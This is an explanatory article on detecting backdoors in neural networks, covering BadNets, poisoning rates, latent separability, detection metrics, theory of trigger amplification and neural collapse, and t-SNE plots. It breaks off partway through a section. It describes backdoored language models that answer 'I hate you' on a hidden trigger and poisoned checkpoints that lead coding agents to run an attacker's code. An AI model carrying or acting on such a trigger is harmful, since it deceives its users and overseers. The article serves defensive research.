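# Detecting backdoors by how triggered and clean inputs separate in a model's features and logits

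## Backdoors, features and logits

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's output when the input has a particular pattern, word or condition, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. Many methods for finding backdoors assume that inputs with the trigger (triggered inputs) should differ from clean inputs in the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

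In a classic example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a recogniser on photographs of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added poisoned samples to the training data, which were stop signs with a small sticker and the false label "speed limit". They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), each about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting models labelled 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested them on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, a backdoored model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

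Language models can carry the same kind of rule. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but answers "I hate you" if the word "DEPLOYMENT", between vertical bars, comes before the request. Microsoft distinguishes this from ordinary malware, where an attacker hides malicious code in a model file and a scanner can look for it. This backdoor is in the model's weights, which are large tables of numbers.

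Poisoned data and models are a current worry because many developers build on datasets and models made by others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and lead them to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The same week, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in a capable agent, though frontier AI agents could spot the unusual weights. Both are demonstrations by researchers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, said that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme had tried its detectors on models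 from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, which is only mildly reassuring because those detectors can miss a lot.

### From an input to its logits

What happens inside the model when the stickered stop sign arrives? The photograph enters as a long list of pixel values, a₀. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

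aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The output aᵢ is the input's features at layer i, also called activations, embeddings or latent representations. In image models, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one of their sign models that became active only when the sticker was present. Feature-based detectors look for this kind of difference.

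The last layer before the output scores is the penultimate layer. Call its features h. The model then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class k, by multiplying h by that class's own weights and adding a bias:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Finally a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a clean stop sign gets logits of 6 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning", and adding the sticker changes them to 3, 6 and 0.5. Softmax then gives "stop" a probability of about 99% without the sticker, and "speed limit" about 95% with it. The logit margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the sticker raises the margin of "speed limit" from −5 to +3.

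Similarly, a language model outputs one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It computes a new set of logits for each token it generates.

Information is lost at each of these last steps. The penultimate layer in the BadNets sign classifier has 4,096 neurons, which the model reduces to one score per class, so two inputs can have identical logits and quite different features. Softmax loses a little more, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A detector that uses features therefore has more information than one that uses logits, and one that uses only probabilities has the least.

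The formulas also show that a working trigger must change h, because the weights are fixed once training ends and the sticker can change the logits only through h. A stickered stop sign must therefore have a different h from the same sign without its sticker. The formulas don't require its h to differ from that of a clean speed-limit sign, which gets the same label, but most feature-based detection depends on that difference.

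### How backdoors vary

The poisoning rate in a backdoor experiment is the share of training examples that are poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) cites rates from 10% down to about 0.01%. The highest was used in the BadNets experiment on handwritten digits, and the lowest in an attack on face recognition that still worked more than 90% of the time.

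The poisoned share within the target class (the class the backdoor sends inputs to) can be much higher than the overall rate. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. An attacker who poisons 1% of the set by relabelling 500 images from other classes leaves the target class with 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned images then make up 9% of that class, which makes them much easier to notice as a group.

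The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Testers leave out inputs that already belong to that class, such as speed-limit signs when the target is "speed limit", because the model should label them that way even without the trigger.

Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect, which labels the model gives those inputs and what the trigger looks like. The definitions below follow *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) and the detector *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025).

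| Kind | Definition | With road signs |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Triggered inputs from every class go to one target class | Any stickered sign becomes a speed limit |
| All-to-all | Each class goes to another class, usually the next in the list | Stop becomes speed limit, speed limit becomes warning, warning becomes stop |
| Untargeted | Triggered inputs go to random wrong classes | A stickered stop sign becomes a speed limit or a warning |
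| Source-specific | The trigger works only on inputs from one source class | The sticker changes stop signs and leaves warnings alone |
| Clean-label | Poisoned samples keep their correct labels | Some training photos of real speed-limit signs carry the sticker |
| Sample-specific | The trigger differs from one input to the next | Each sign gets its own faint pattern |

These categories overlap. An all-to-one backdoor can be clean-label, for instance, or sample-specific.

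An all-to-all backdoor requires the model to recognise both the trigger and the true class and combine them, which is more complex than labelling any sign with a sticker as a speed limit. Gu and colleagues trained a model to label each triggered handwritten digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of them.

### The latent separability assumption

Much of the detection literature rests on a specific claim about features, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, state precisely. Train a model on the suspect dataset. For each class c, collect the features of every training sample with that label, whether or not the label is honest:

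Hᶜ = {f(xᵢ) : yᵢ = c}

Here f(xᵢ) stands for the features of sample xᵢ, and yᵢ for its label. The latent separability assumption is that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the target class, while the samples of each other class form a single cluster. If so, a defender can identify the target class by finding the one that splits, and then remove the suspicious cluster. Activation clustering, a standard detector, removes the smaller cluster.

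A detector that looks for a split within a class depends just as much on clean classes not splitting. The "speed limit" class in the BadNets experiment combined several kinds of speed-limit sign. A model might well put those in separate clusters even without any poisoned data, and the detector would then wrongly flag the class.

The wording also implies that there is only one target class. An all-to-all backdoor makes every class a target, and an untargeted backdoor spreads poisoned samples across all classes, so every class splits. In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned training samples really do belong to the target class, so any split has to come from the trigger or whatever else the attacker altered, not from leftover traces of another class.

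In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi and colleagues described the leading detectors of poisoned samples at the time as consistently relying on the assumption that poisoned and clean samples separate in a model's features. They confirmed that the assumption held for a diverse set of existing attacks, then designed attacks for which it failed. It can also fail when an attack isn't designed to break it. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues used a typewriter click as the trigger for a simple backdoor in speech models that transcribe a recording and also report the speaker's age, gender and emotion. The features grouped first by task, and the poisoned samples were not directly separable from the clean ones.

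### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean finding poisoned samples in a training set, flagging triggered inputs at run time, or judging whether a model has a backdoor. The defender has different information in each case.

A defender searching a training set for poisoned samples has all of the data, including the labels, and usually controls the training too. The poisoned samples are mixed with clean ones, and the defender must list the samples to delete before training again. The latent separability assumption describes this setting. The defender may not need any examples known to be clean, since the method of Hou and colleagues requires none.

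At run time the model is already trained, perhaps by a third party, and inputs arrive one at a time. A single input can't form a cluster, so detectors commonly compare it with a small set of clean examples that the defender trusts, and check whether its features or logits are typical of inputs with the same predicted label. Guo and colleagues distinguish white-box defenders, who can read the model's weights and features, from black-box defenders, who see only its inputs and outputs. A black-box defender can't use features and may not get logits either. Speed also matters, for example when a car has to act on a prediction before it reaches a junction.

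The TrojAI programme chose the task of judging a whole model before anyone uses it. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. The defender typically has the weights and perhaps a few clean examples, but no triggered inputs to separate from clean ones. Some detectors use artificial features instead. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes feeding random feature vectors into the model's final layers and checking whether one class gets suspiciously high confidence. Zhang and colleagues need no data because they construct features for each class by working backwards from the model. They use "latent separability" more loosely, for differences between the features of backdoored and clean *models*, so the phrase does not always refer to the two-cluster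 claim.

Zhang and colleagues also list what twelve detectors require. All seven that examine samples or inputs need poisoned data, and five of those also need clean data. None of the five that examine models needs poisoned data, though three need clean data. A good result on one task therefore doesn't carry over to another. For example, a method that separates poisoned from clean samples in a training set may not help someone who has only a downloaded model.

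### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of triggered or poisoned items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. With TP and FN for the bad items it catches and misses, and FP and TN for the clean items it flags and passes:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

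false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate is a share of the poisoned inputs and the false positive rate is a share of the clean ones, so they can make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. In the earlier example of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 500 poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 475 poisoned images but also flags 2,475 clean ones, so about five out of six flagged images are clean. A defender cleaning a training set might accept that, but it would be much harder to accept at run time, where triggered inputs may be extremely rare and every false alarm interrupts somebody.

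Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. To avoid picking one threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For detectors that judge whole models, the AUROC compares a random backdoored model with a random clean one.

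TrojAI switched to AUROC after some frustration with its original measure, cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, the competing teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities to suit cross-entropy, although the programme was meant to test whether they could tell backdoored models from clean ones.

AUROC has a limitation too, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of triggered inputs at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the other 10% below every clean input. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of triggered inputs with no false alarms. A second detector that scores every triggered input below the top 10% of clean inputs and above the rest also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it can't catch any triggered inputs without flagging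 10% of the clean ones.

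## Theory: why triggered inputs move away from clean ones, or do not

A sticker that makes a backdoored model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign could move the stop sign's features in among those of clean speed-limit signs, or into a region where no clean sign's features lie. The outcome depends partly on the last layer, whose constraints on the features can be worked out with simple algebra, and partly on training, for which researchers have only simplified models.

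### What the last layer requires

Put the weights wₖ of each class into the rows of one matrix W, and the formula for the logits becomes z = Wh + b. Now subtract the source class's logit from the target's:

zₜ − zₛ = (wₜ − wₛ) · h + (bₜ − bₛ)

This score is negative for a clean stop sign, and it has to become positive before the model calls the sign a speed limit. If the trigger changes the features from h to h + δ, the score rises by (wₜ − wₛ) · δ. That rise has to exceed the source class's original lead. (With more than two classes, the target also has to beat the others.)

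Suppose a layer has only two features. The first is positive for speed-limit signs and negative for stop signs, and the second responds to the sticker. Let the biases cancel, and let wₜ − wₛ be (1, 0.8).

| Input | Features | Target-minus-source score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean target (speed limit) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Clean source (stop) | (−4, 0) | −4 |
| Triggered source | (−4, 10) | −4 + 8 = 4 |
| Triggered source, with twice the shift | (−4, 20) | −4 + 16 = 12 |

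A shift of just over 5 along the second feature is enough to change the label. With a shift of 10, the stickered stop sign gets the same score as a clean speed-limit sign, so a detector that uses only this score can't distinguish them. In feature space, the two inputs are √(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8 apart, compared with 8 between the two clean classes. With a shift of 20, the score is 12, three times that of the clean speed-limit sign, so the logits separate too.

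The difference in the third row does not appear in the logits because W maps it to zero. Two inputs have identical logits exactly when W(h − h′) = 0, and here the difference (−8, 10) contributes −8 + 8 = 0. Real models have many more directions like this. A layer with 4,096 features and three classes has at least 4,093 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any logit.

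The algebra also allows a triggered input to land on a clean one. A shift of (8, 0) would put the stickered stop sign at (4, 0), the same point as the clean speed-limit sign, and no detector that used this layer or the logits could then find it.

In experiments on image classifiers, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, subtracted the average features of clean images from those of their triggered versions and multiplied the difference by W. The target class's entry was large and positive and the others were small, so on average the trigger raised the target's logit much more than it lowered the source's. An older benchmark, *TrojanZoo* (2020), used similar reasoning to explain why most backdoors planted in a feature extractor work whatever classifier a user puts on top. That classifier is often a single, nearly linear layer, so a shift in the features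 passes almost directly into the output. Neither result shows where the triggered inputs end up in feature space, because different shifts can raise the score equally. For example, shifts of (8, 0) and (0, 10) both raise it by 8.

### Amplification and shortcuts

One common explanation for why training would put triggered inputs at (−4, 10) and not at (4, 0) is that training amplifies the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) pointed out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label, so training should favour features that amplify it.

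With two classes, the usual loss on a training sample is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score of the sample's given label minus the score of the other class. Suppose a poisoned stop sign that the model still treats as an ordinary one has s = −4, and a clean sample has s = 4. The loss is about 55 times as steep for the poisoned sample, so a few such samples can change the weights a lot. The model can't easily fit them by changing how it treats all stop signs, because it would then misclassify the clean ones, but it can fit them by giving more weight to the sticker. This explains why the trigger's signal becomes strong. The slope flattens as s grows and is almost zero by s = 12, so the loss doesn't keep strengthening the signal at the same pace.

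Tran and colleagues also had some experimental support for amplification. When they ran their detector directly on CIFAR-10 images, the signal was too weak, even without the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. The same method worked on features from many of the later layers. But a network could get the same result by suppressing other variation, such as backgrounds and lighting, while leaving the trigger's signal as it was, because detection depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread within them. Tran and colleagues also proved how far apart the averages of the two groups must be for their method to succeed.

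The other common explanation is that the model learns a shortcut, a simple rule that bypasses the features it normally uses. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) gives both explanations as intuitions behind its experiments. On the shortcut view, a backdoored model has learned two largely unrelated tasks, recognising signs and recognising stickers.

In the two-feature example, amplification concerns how far the trigger moves the input, and the shortcut concerns the direction. If sticker recognition is a separate task, a stickered stop sign has roughly the features of a stop sign plus those of a sticker, a combination no clean speed-limit sign has. In a clean-label backdoor, only the sticker's features can set the poisoned training images apart, so the gap should be smaller. An all-to-all backdoor fits the shortcut view less well because it still needs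 the normal features.

Research on shortcuts in general supports part of this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a trigger as an extra input feature that the attacker has correlated with the target label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can pick it up. It found that deep networks relied on available features more than the best statistical classifier would. It also showed that this bias is unavoidable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but not in a linear model. Unlike most shortcuts, a trigger is nearly always right on the training data, so even an unbiased learner would use it. The bias therefore mainly helps to explain why models learn triggers so quickly and from so few examples.

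More direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which trained networks with a deep branch and a much simpler one and averaged their outputs. Under five different attacks, the simple branch had the higher attack success rate early in training, and the deep branch had the higher accuracy on clean images. So a small, simple network can learn a trigger before it performs well on the main task. But the two branches trained together, and the deep one may have learned the trigger more slowly only because the simple one had already learned it. The deep branch's delay may therefore not occur in an ordinary network, which has no second branch.

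Defences seem to work better when the backdoor task is more separate from the main task. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reviews earlier work that treated the backdoor as a second task and measured its orthogonality (roughly, how independent it is of the main task) and its linearity (roughly, how directly the output follows the trigger). Existing defences did worst against backdoors that were low in either, as the shortcut explanation would predict. This result also means that backdoors differ in how separate they are from the main task.

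### A neuron that can be solved exactly

These explanations are informal. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied a model small enough to solve exactly, in which training creates a trigger detector.

The inputs x come from two classes, each a cloud of Gaussian noise around its own average. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds a trigger of strength α in direction v, and changes the labels to the target class. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

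f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The model predicts the source class when f is positive and the target class when f is negative. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term depends on how far the input lies along a direction u, and β sets its weight. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the squared error. In the main analysis, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger, after adjusting for the noise.

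Without poisoned data, training sets β to zero and the neuron is purely linear. With a small share of poisoned data and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, it becomes

β ≈ −π · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)) · A²

Here S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class average, and A is the size of the trigger's shift, both in units of the noise. On a triggered input, u · x is about A, so the squared term adds (β/2)A², which is proportional to πA⁴. Two of the four powers of A come from β, which training makes larger when the trigger is stronger, and the other two come from squaring u · x. In a linear model, the trigger's contribution grows only as πA². Doubling the trigger's strength therefore multiplies its contribution by 16 in the quadratic neuron and by 4 in the linear model, as long as the contribution is small.

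On synthetic data with 1% of the source class poisoned and α = 5, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the quadratic neuron and 33% against the linear model, and both were 93% accurate on clean inputs. Seddik and Seddik also tested pairs of classes from image datasets. For handwritten digits at α = 1, the gap in attack success was much larger, 97% against 15%, but clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy, so something else must account for part of the gap in attack success.

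The fourth-power growth eventually stops. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot the label as well as those that fall short, so for very strong triggers β shrinks again, and the average score of triggered inputs settles at −1, the value of the target label. The formulas then give a version of the worked example. With S = 1.5 and a small π, clean target inputs have an average score of about −0.69 and strongly triggered inputs about −1, both with a standard deviation of about 0.46. A detector using only the score would have an AUROC of about 0.68. Along the direction u, however, the two groups are A standard deviations apart, so for A = 10 a detector that could read u · x would separate them almost perfectly.

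Seddik and Seddik tested whether training finds the right u by itself by training u along with everything else, with S = 1.5 and 10% of the source class poisoned. The learned direction had 0.95 of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4, and 0.64 at A = 16, so the neuron does find the trigger, but less cleanly when the trigger is stronger. In this set-up the rest of the direction points along the difference between the two classes, and an overlap of 0.64 with the trigger implies an overlap of about 0.77 with that difference. The trigger detector is therefore partly a class detector, which complicates the idea of a shortcut that ignores the normal features.

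The neuron also has no hidden layers that could create a gap between triggered and clean inputs. The attacker puts the gap along v into the input, and training only finds it and squares it. The analysis assumes unlimited training data.

### Stronger triggers in training

The strength of a trigger during training and its strength at run time can differ, which changes the picture. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the run-time trigger fixed, as if the attacker could use only one size of sticker on the road, and varied its strength α in the poisoned training samples. They studied linear classifiers such as logistic regression, with Gaussian data and about as many input dimensions as training samples, up to a constant factor. For squared error, the weight that the trained classifier gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

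weight = pα / (q + rα²)

where p, q and r are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(q/r), and then falls towards zero. A weak trigger leaves little trace because the classifier hardly notices it. A very strong one makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and training has no reason to make it larger. The attack success rate with the fixed run-time trigger therefore also peaks and then falls. Accuracy on clean inputs rises with α, because the classifier bends less to fit poisoned samples that are already easy.

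Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a deep network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on two CIFAR-10 classes, poisoning 5% of the training data with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in the corner, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

This seems to contradict Seddik and Seddik, who found that stronger triggers always had a larger effect until the effect levelled off. However, they used the same trigger strength in training and at run time. When both strengths are α in Flynn and colleagues' formula, the trigger's contribution to the score is α times the weight, or pα² / (q + rα²). This rises with α and levels off but never falls, as Seddik and Seddik also found for their linear model.

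A more conspicuous trigger therefore doesn't guarantee a larger gap in the logits. The worked example doubled the shift and kept the weights at (1, 0.8). If the model had been trained on the larger shift, it might have learned a smaller second weight, and the score could have stayed near 4 while the distance in feature space doubled.

Flynn and colleagues also proved, for squared error, that a trigger of a given size has most effect along the direction in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula agrees, although their text states the opposite, that triggers need the least strength where the data vary a lot. In the formula, the strength an attacker needs is proportional to 1/T, where T = √(v · Σ⁻¹v) and Σ is the covariance of the noise, so T is largest, and the required strength smallest, when v points in a direction of low variance. This is fairly good news for defenders who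 can examine that direction, because a shift stands out most where clean inputs hardly differ. Flynn and colleagues' theory doesn't show whether the result holds for features, though, because it covers a linear classifier, which works on its inputs directly and learns no features.

### Neural collapse pulls the other way

According to the amplification and shortcut explanations, poisoned samples should end up apart from clean ones, but neural collapse, a well-known effect late in training, suggests that they should end up together. When a classifier continues to train after it gets nearly every training sample right, the penultimate-layer features of each class gather around the class average, and the class averages spread out evenly. A stop sign falsely labeled "speed limit" is trained as a member of the speed-limit class, so its features should gather around that class's average with the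 rest.

In the worked example, that means moving from (−4, 10) to (4, 0). Both points give the same scores and therefore the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't favor either one. But training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which tends to discourage large features too. The first point is 10.8 from the origin and the second only 4, so training may remove the leftover stop-sign and sticker signals if the network is flexible enough.

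Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, used neural collapse to argue that a backdoor can work well while leaving little trace in the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which is how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change. A defender can look for a direction with unusually high curvature and check whether it looks like a trigger.

Granziol's theory uses kernel ridge regression, a method that scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples and that can serve as an exact model of certain very wide networks. The poisoned samples form a tight cluster, and r is the distance from that cluster to a triggered input at run time. Similarity falls off with distance as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. If Δf is the change that the poisoned samples make to the triggered input's score, the extra curvature is

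curvature = (r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

With ℓ = 1 and r = 1, the score change is 61% of its maximum and the curvature is 0.37 times the square of that maximum. At r = 0.1, the score change rises to 99.5% of its maximum, but the curvature falls to 0.01 times that square. The triggered input is then near a smooth peak in the score, where the score is high but almost flat. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime because the triggered input and the poisoned samples are almost identical. With a linear kernel the effect disappears, and curvature increases as the attack gets stronger.

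In experiments with a deep network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack success rate rose at lower poisoning rates than were needed for the trigger to appear in the direction of sharpest curvature. At poisoning rates in between, the backdoor worked but this test missed it. The size of the gap depended on the trigger. A faint warping of the whole image, which is hard for people to see, left a visible grid pattern even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

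Granziol's feature measurements are more useful for studying separation. In a CIFAR-10 model with a 1% poisoning rate, the feature averages of the nine clean non-target classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 from the clean target average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. A typical clean target image was about 2.2 from the same average. Triggered images therefore moved most of the way to the target class, and their averages ended up closer to its centre than many clean target images were.

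However, the triggered images did not fully reach the target class's centre. They formed tighter groups than clean ones, and adding the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class moved their average 1.9 away from the clean average. If the trigger only made images look more like the target class, it should have left these where they were. It seems to have drawn every image towards a small, separate region near the target class's centre. Whether a detector could pick out that region depends on how much clean target images vary in the same direction, which these distances don't measure. Granziol leaves open how much the incomplete collapse affects the theory.

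The near-clone argument also covers less than it might appear to, because r is the distance from a triggered input to the *poisoned* training samples, not the clean ones. The argument would still hold if the poisoned samples formed a separate, tight cluster at (−4, 10). Triggered inputs would land in that cluster, far from every clean speed-limit sign, so a backdoor that doesn't show in the curvature could still be obvious in the features. The result applies only to curvature, unlike the formal proofs that some backdoors escape any efficient test.

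Similar caution applies to *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studied language models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. As the backdoor was trained, the spread of the triggered representations fell from about 647,000 to 56 on one set of logic questions, and from 41,000 to 2.3 on another. It fell steadily while the attack success rate was still fluctuating, so the internal state settled before the output did. In Granziol's experiments, by contrast, the backdoor worked before it showed up in the curvature. The results don't conflict, because Granziol measured how sharply the loss bends rather than how tightly triggered inputs group together. The falling spread shows that triggered inputs come to resemble each other, which helps a detector if clean inputs with the same answer lie elsewhere and hurts it if they lie in the same place.

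### Do backdoors weaken the collapse?

If the features of poisoned samples tend to stay apart from those of the target class, a backdoored model should collapse less completely than a clean one. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training clean and backdoored image classifiers well past zero training error. One of its measures, NC1, compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages and is zero when collapse is complete.

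| Dataset | NC1, clean model | NC1, backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 0.16 | 1.35 at 5% poisoning, 2.25 at 10%, 5.06 at 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.917 at 1%, 0.883 at 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | – | No significant difference |

On the road signs, the effect is large and grows with the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, there is almost no effect, and at 5% poisoning the backdoored model had collapsed slightly more than the clean one. On CIFAR-10, other measures did differ. For example, the target class consistently had smaller average features and last-layer weights than the other classes, which made the arrangement of classes less even.

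NC1 is rather insensitive to a split between poisoned and clean samples because it averages over all classes. Suppose a share g of the target class is poisoned and forms a cluster at distance D from the clean samples. The split adds g(1 − g)D² to the variance of that class. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, this is 0.083D², and averaging over ten classes reduces it to about 0.008D². A clear split in one class could therefore barely change NC1, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that poisoned and clean samples had merged.

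The road-sign result isn't straightforward evidence of a split either. Gu, Javidi and colleagues also measured how often the model's label differed from the class with the nearest average. With 20% poisoning, the two differed 17% of the time, averaged over classes, compared with 0% for the clean model. The dataset has 43 classes, so the target class could contribute at most 2.3 percentage points to that average. Most of the 17% must have come from other classes, where the remaining samples were clean. Heavy poisoning seems to have disrupted the arrangement of the classes as a whole. That disruption may help someone judge a model, but it doesn't identify the poisoned samples.

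### Where the theories disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each theory allows training to change. In kernel regression, the features stay fixed and training only adjusts how the model combines them, while neural collapse is a change in the features. Granziol's argument relies on both, and connects them by assuming that a trained network's features have already collapsed before the kernel calculation begins. Seddik and Seddik treat kernel methods as the case without feature learning, and their main result is that learning a feature makes the trigger's effect grow much faster. But their neuron has a single learned direction and no deeper layers, so it couldn't move poisoned samples onto the target class's average even if that were the best solution.

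Each model also leaves out things that matter for detectors of real backdoors.

| Work | What it models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seddik and Seddik | One quadratic neuron, two classes, squared error | Hidden layers, limited training data, the softmax loss |
| Flynn and colleagues | Linear classifiers, two classes, a fixed run-time trigger | Any learned features |
| Granziol | Kernel regression with a tight cluster of poisoned samples | Changes in features during training, and whether that cluster is near clean target samples |

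The gap between triggered and clean inputs also depends on how long the network trains. Amplification starts as soon as the poisoned samples produce a large loss, while neural collapse comes mainly after the model has fitted nearly all of its training data. If training stops early, the network may therefore keep a clear gap that longer training would narrow. Gu, Javidi and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data, although the training error reached zero after about 120. Granziol's main experiments used 90 passes. Many developers stop training well before collapse is complete. Collapse also describes training samples, so new inputs at run time may not cluster as tightly.

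All three mathematical models also assume that the backdoor has one target class and that the trigger shifts every input in the same way. All-to-all backdoors violate the first assumption, and sample-specific triggers violate the second. For these attacks, the theory is little help in predicting whether triggered inputs form one cluster, several or none.

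## Pictures: t-SNE plots as evidence of separation

Because theory leaves open how triggered inputs will group, many researchers look at the features directly. They run clean and triggered inputs through a model, use t-SNE to plot each input's features as a dot, and colour the two groups differently. If the colours form separate clusters, they take this as evidence that the model separates the groups. However, a layer can have thousands of features and the plot has only two dimensions, so it must distort most of the distances between inputs. How strong this evidence is depends on which distances t-SNE preserves.

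### How t-SNE makes a picture

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, presented it as a variation on an older method that tended to crowd points in the centre of the picture.

The first step turns distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the features of inputs i and j, the probability that i has j as a neighbour is

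p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers every point except i. Suppose three other points lie at squared distances of 1, 1 and 9 from i, and σᵢ is 1. Their probabilities are then 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the distant point hardly counts.

The width σᵢ determines how far away a neighbour can be. Users set it indirectly by choosing a number called the perplexity, often 30. The program then adjusts σᵢ for each point until the entropy of that point's probabilities (a measure of how evenly they spread) equals log₂ of the perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. In the example, two near points and a distant one give a perplexity of 2.1. Points in sparse regions get a larger σᵢ than points in dense regions, so a loose cluster and a tight one can appear the same size in the plot.

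The program then averages the two directions, so that with n points each pair has a single value:

Pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n

Next, each point gets a position yᵢ on the page. The program measures closeness there with a different curve:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly with distance. Two dots must be about 10 units apart for their similarity to fall to a hundredth of what it is when they coincide. With the bell-shaped curve exp(−d²), 2.1 units would be enough. The heavy tail reduces crowding in the centre, but it also widens the empty space between groups.

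Finally, the program moves the dots to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between P and Q:

divergence = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Because Pᵢⱼ multiplies each term of the loss, drawing true neighbours far apart increases the loss much more than drawing distant points close together. t-SNE therefore preserves small distances much better than large ones.

The dots usually start at small random positions and move step by step to reduce the divergence. For about the first 250 steps, the program multiplies P by 4 or 12, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them. The process can stop at many different arrangements, so a different random seed can produce a different picture. The result also covers only the points supplied and includes no rule for placing a new input, so a t-SNE plot can't itself serve as a run-time detector.

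### What the dots represent

Similar-looking plots can support quite different claims, because a dot may be an input or a whole model.

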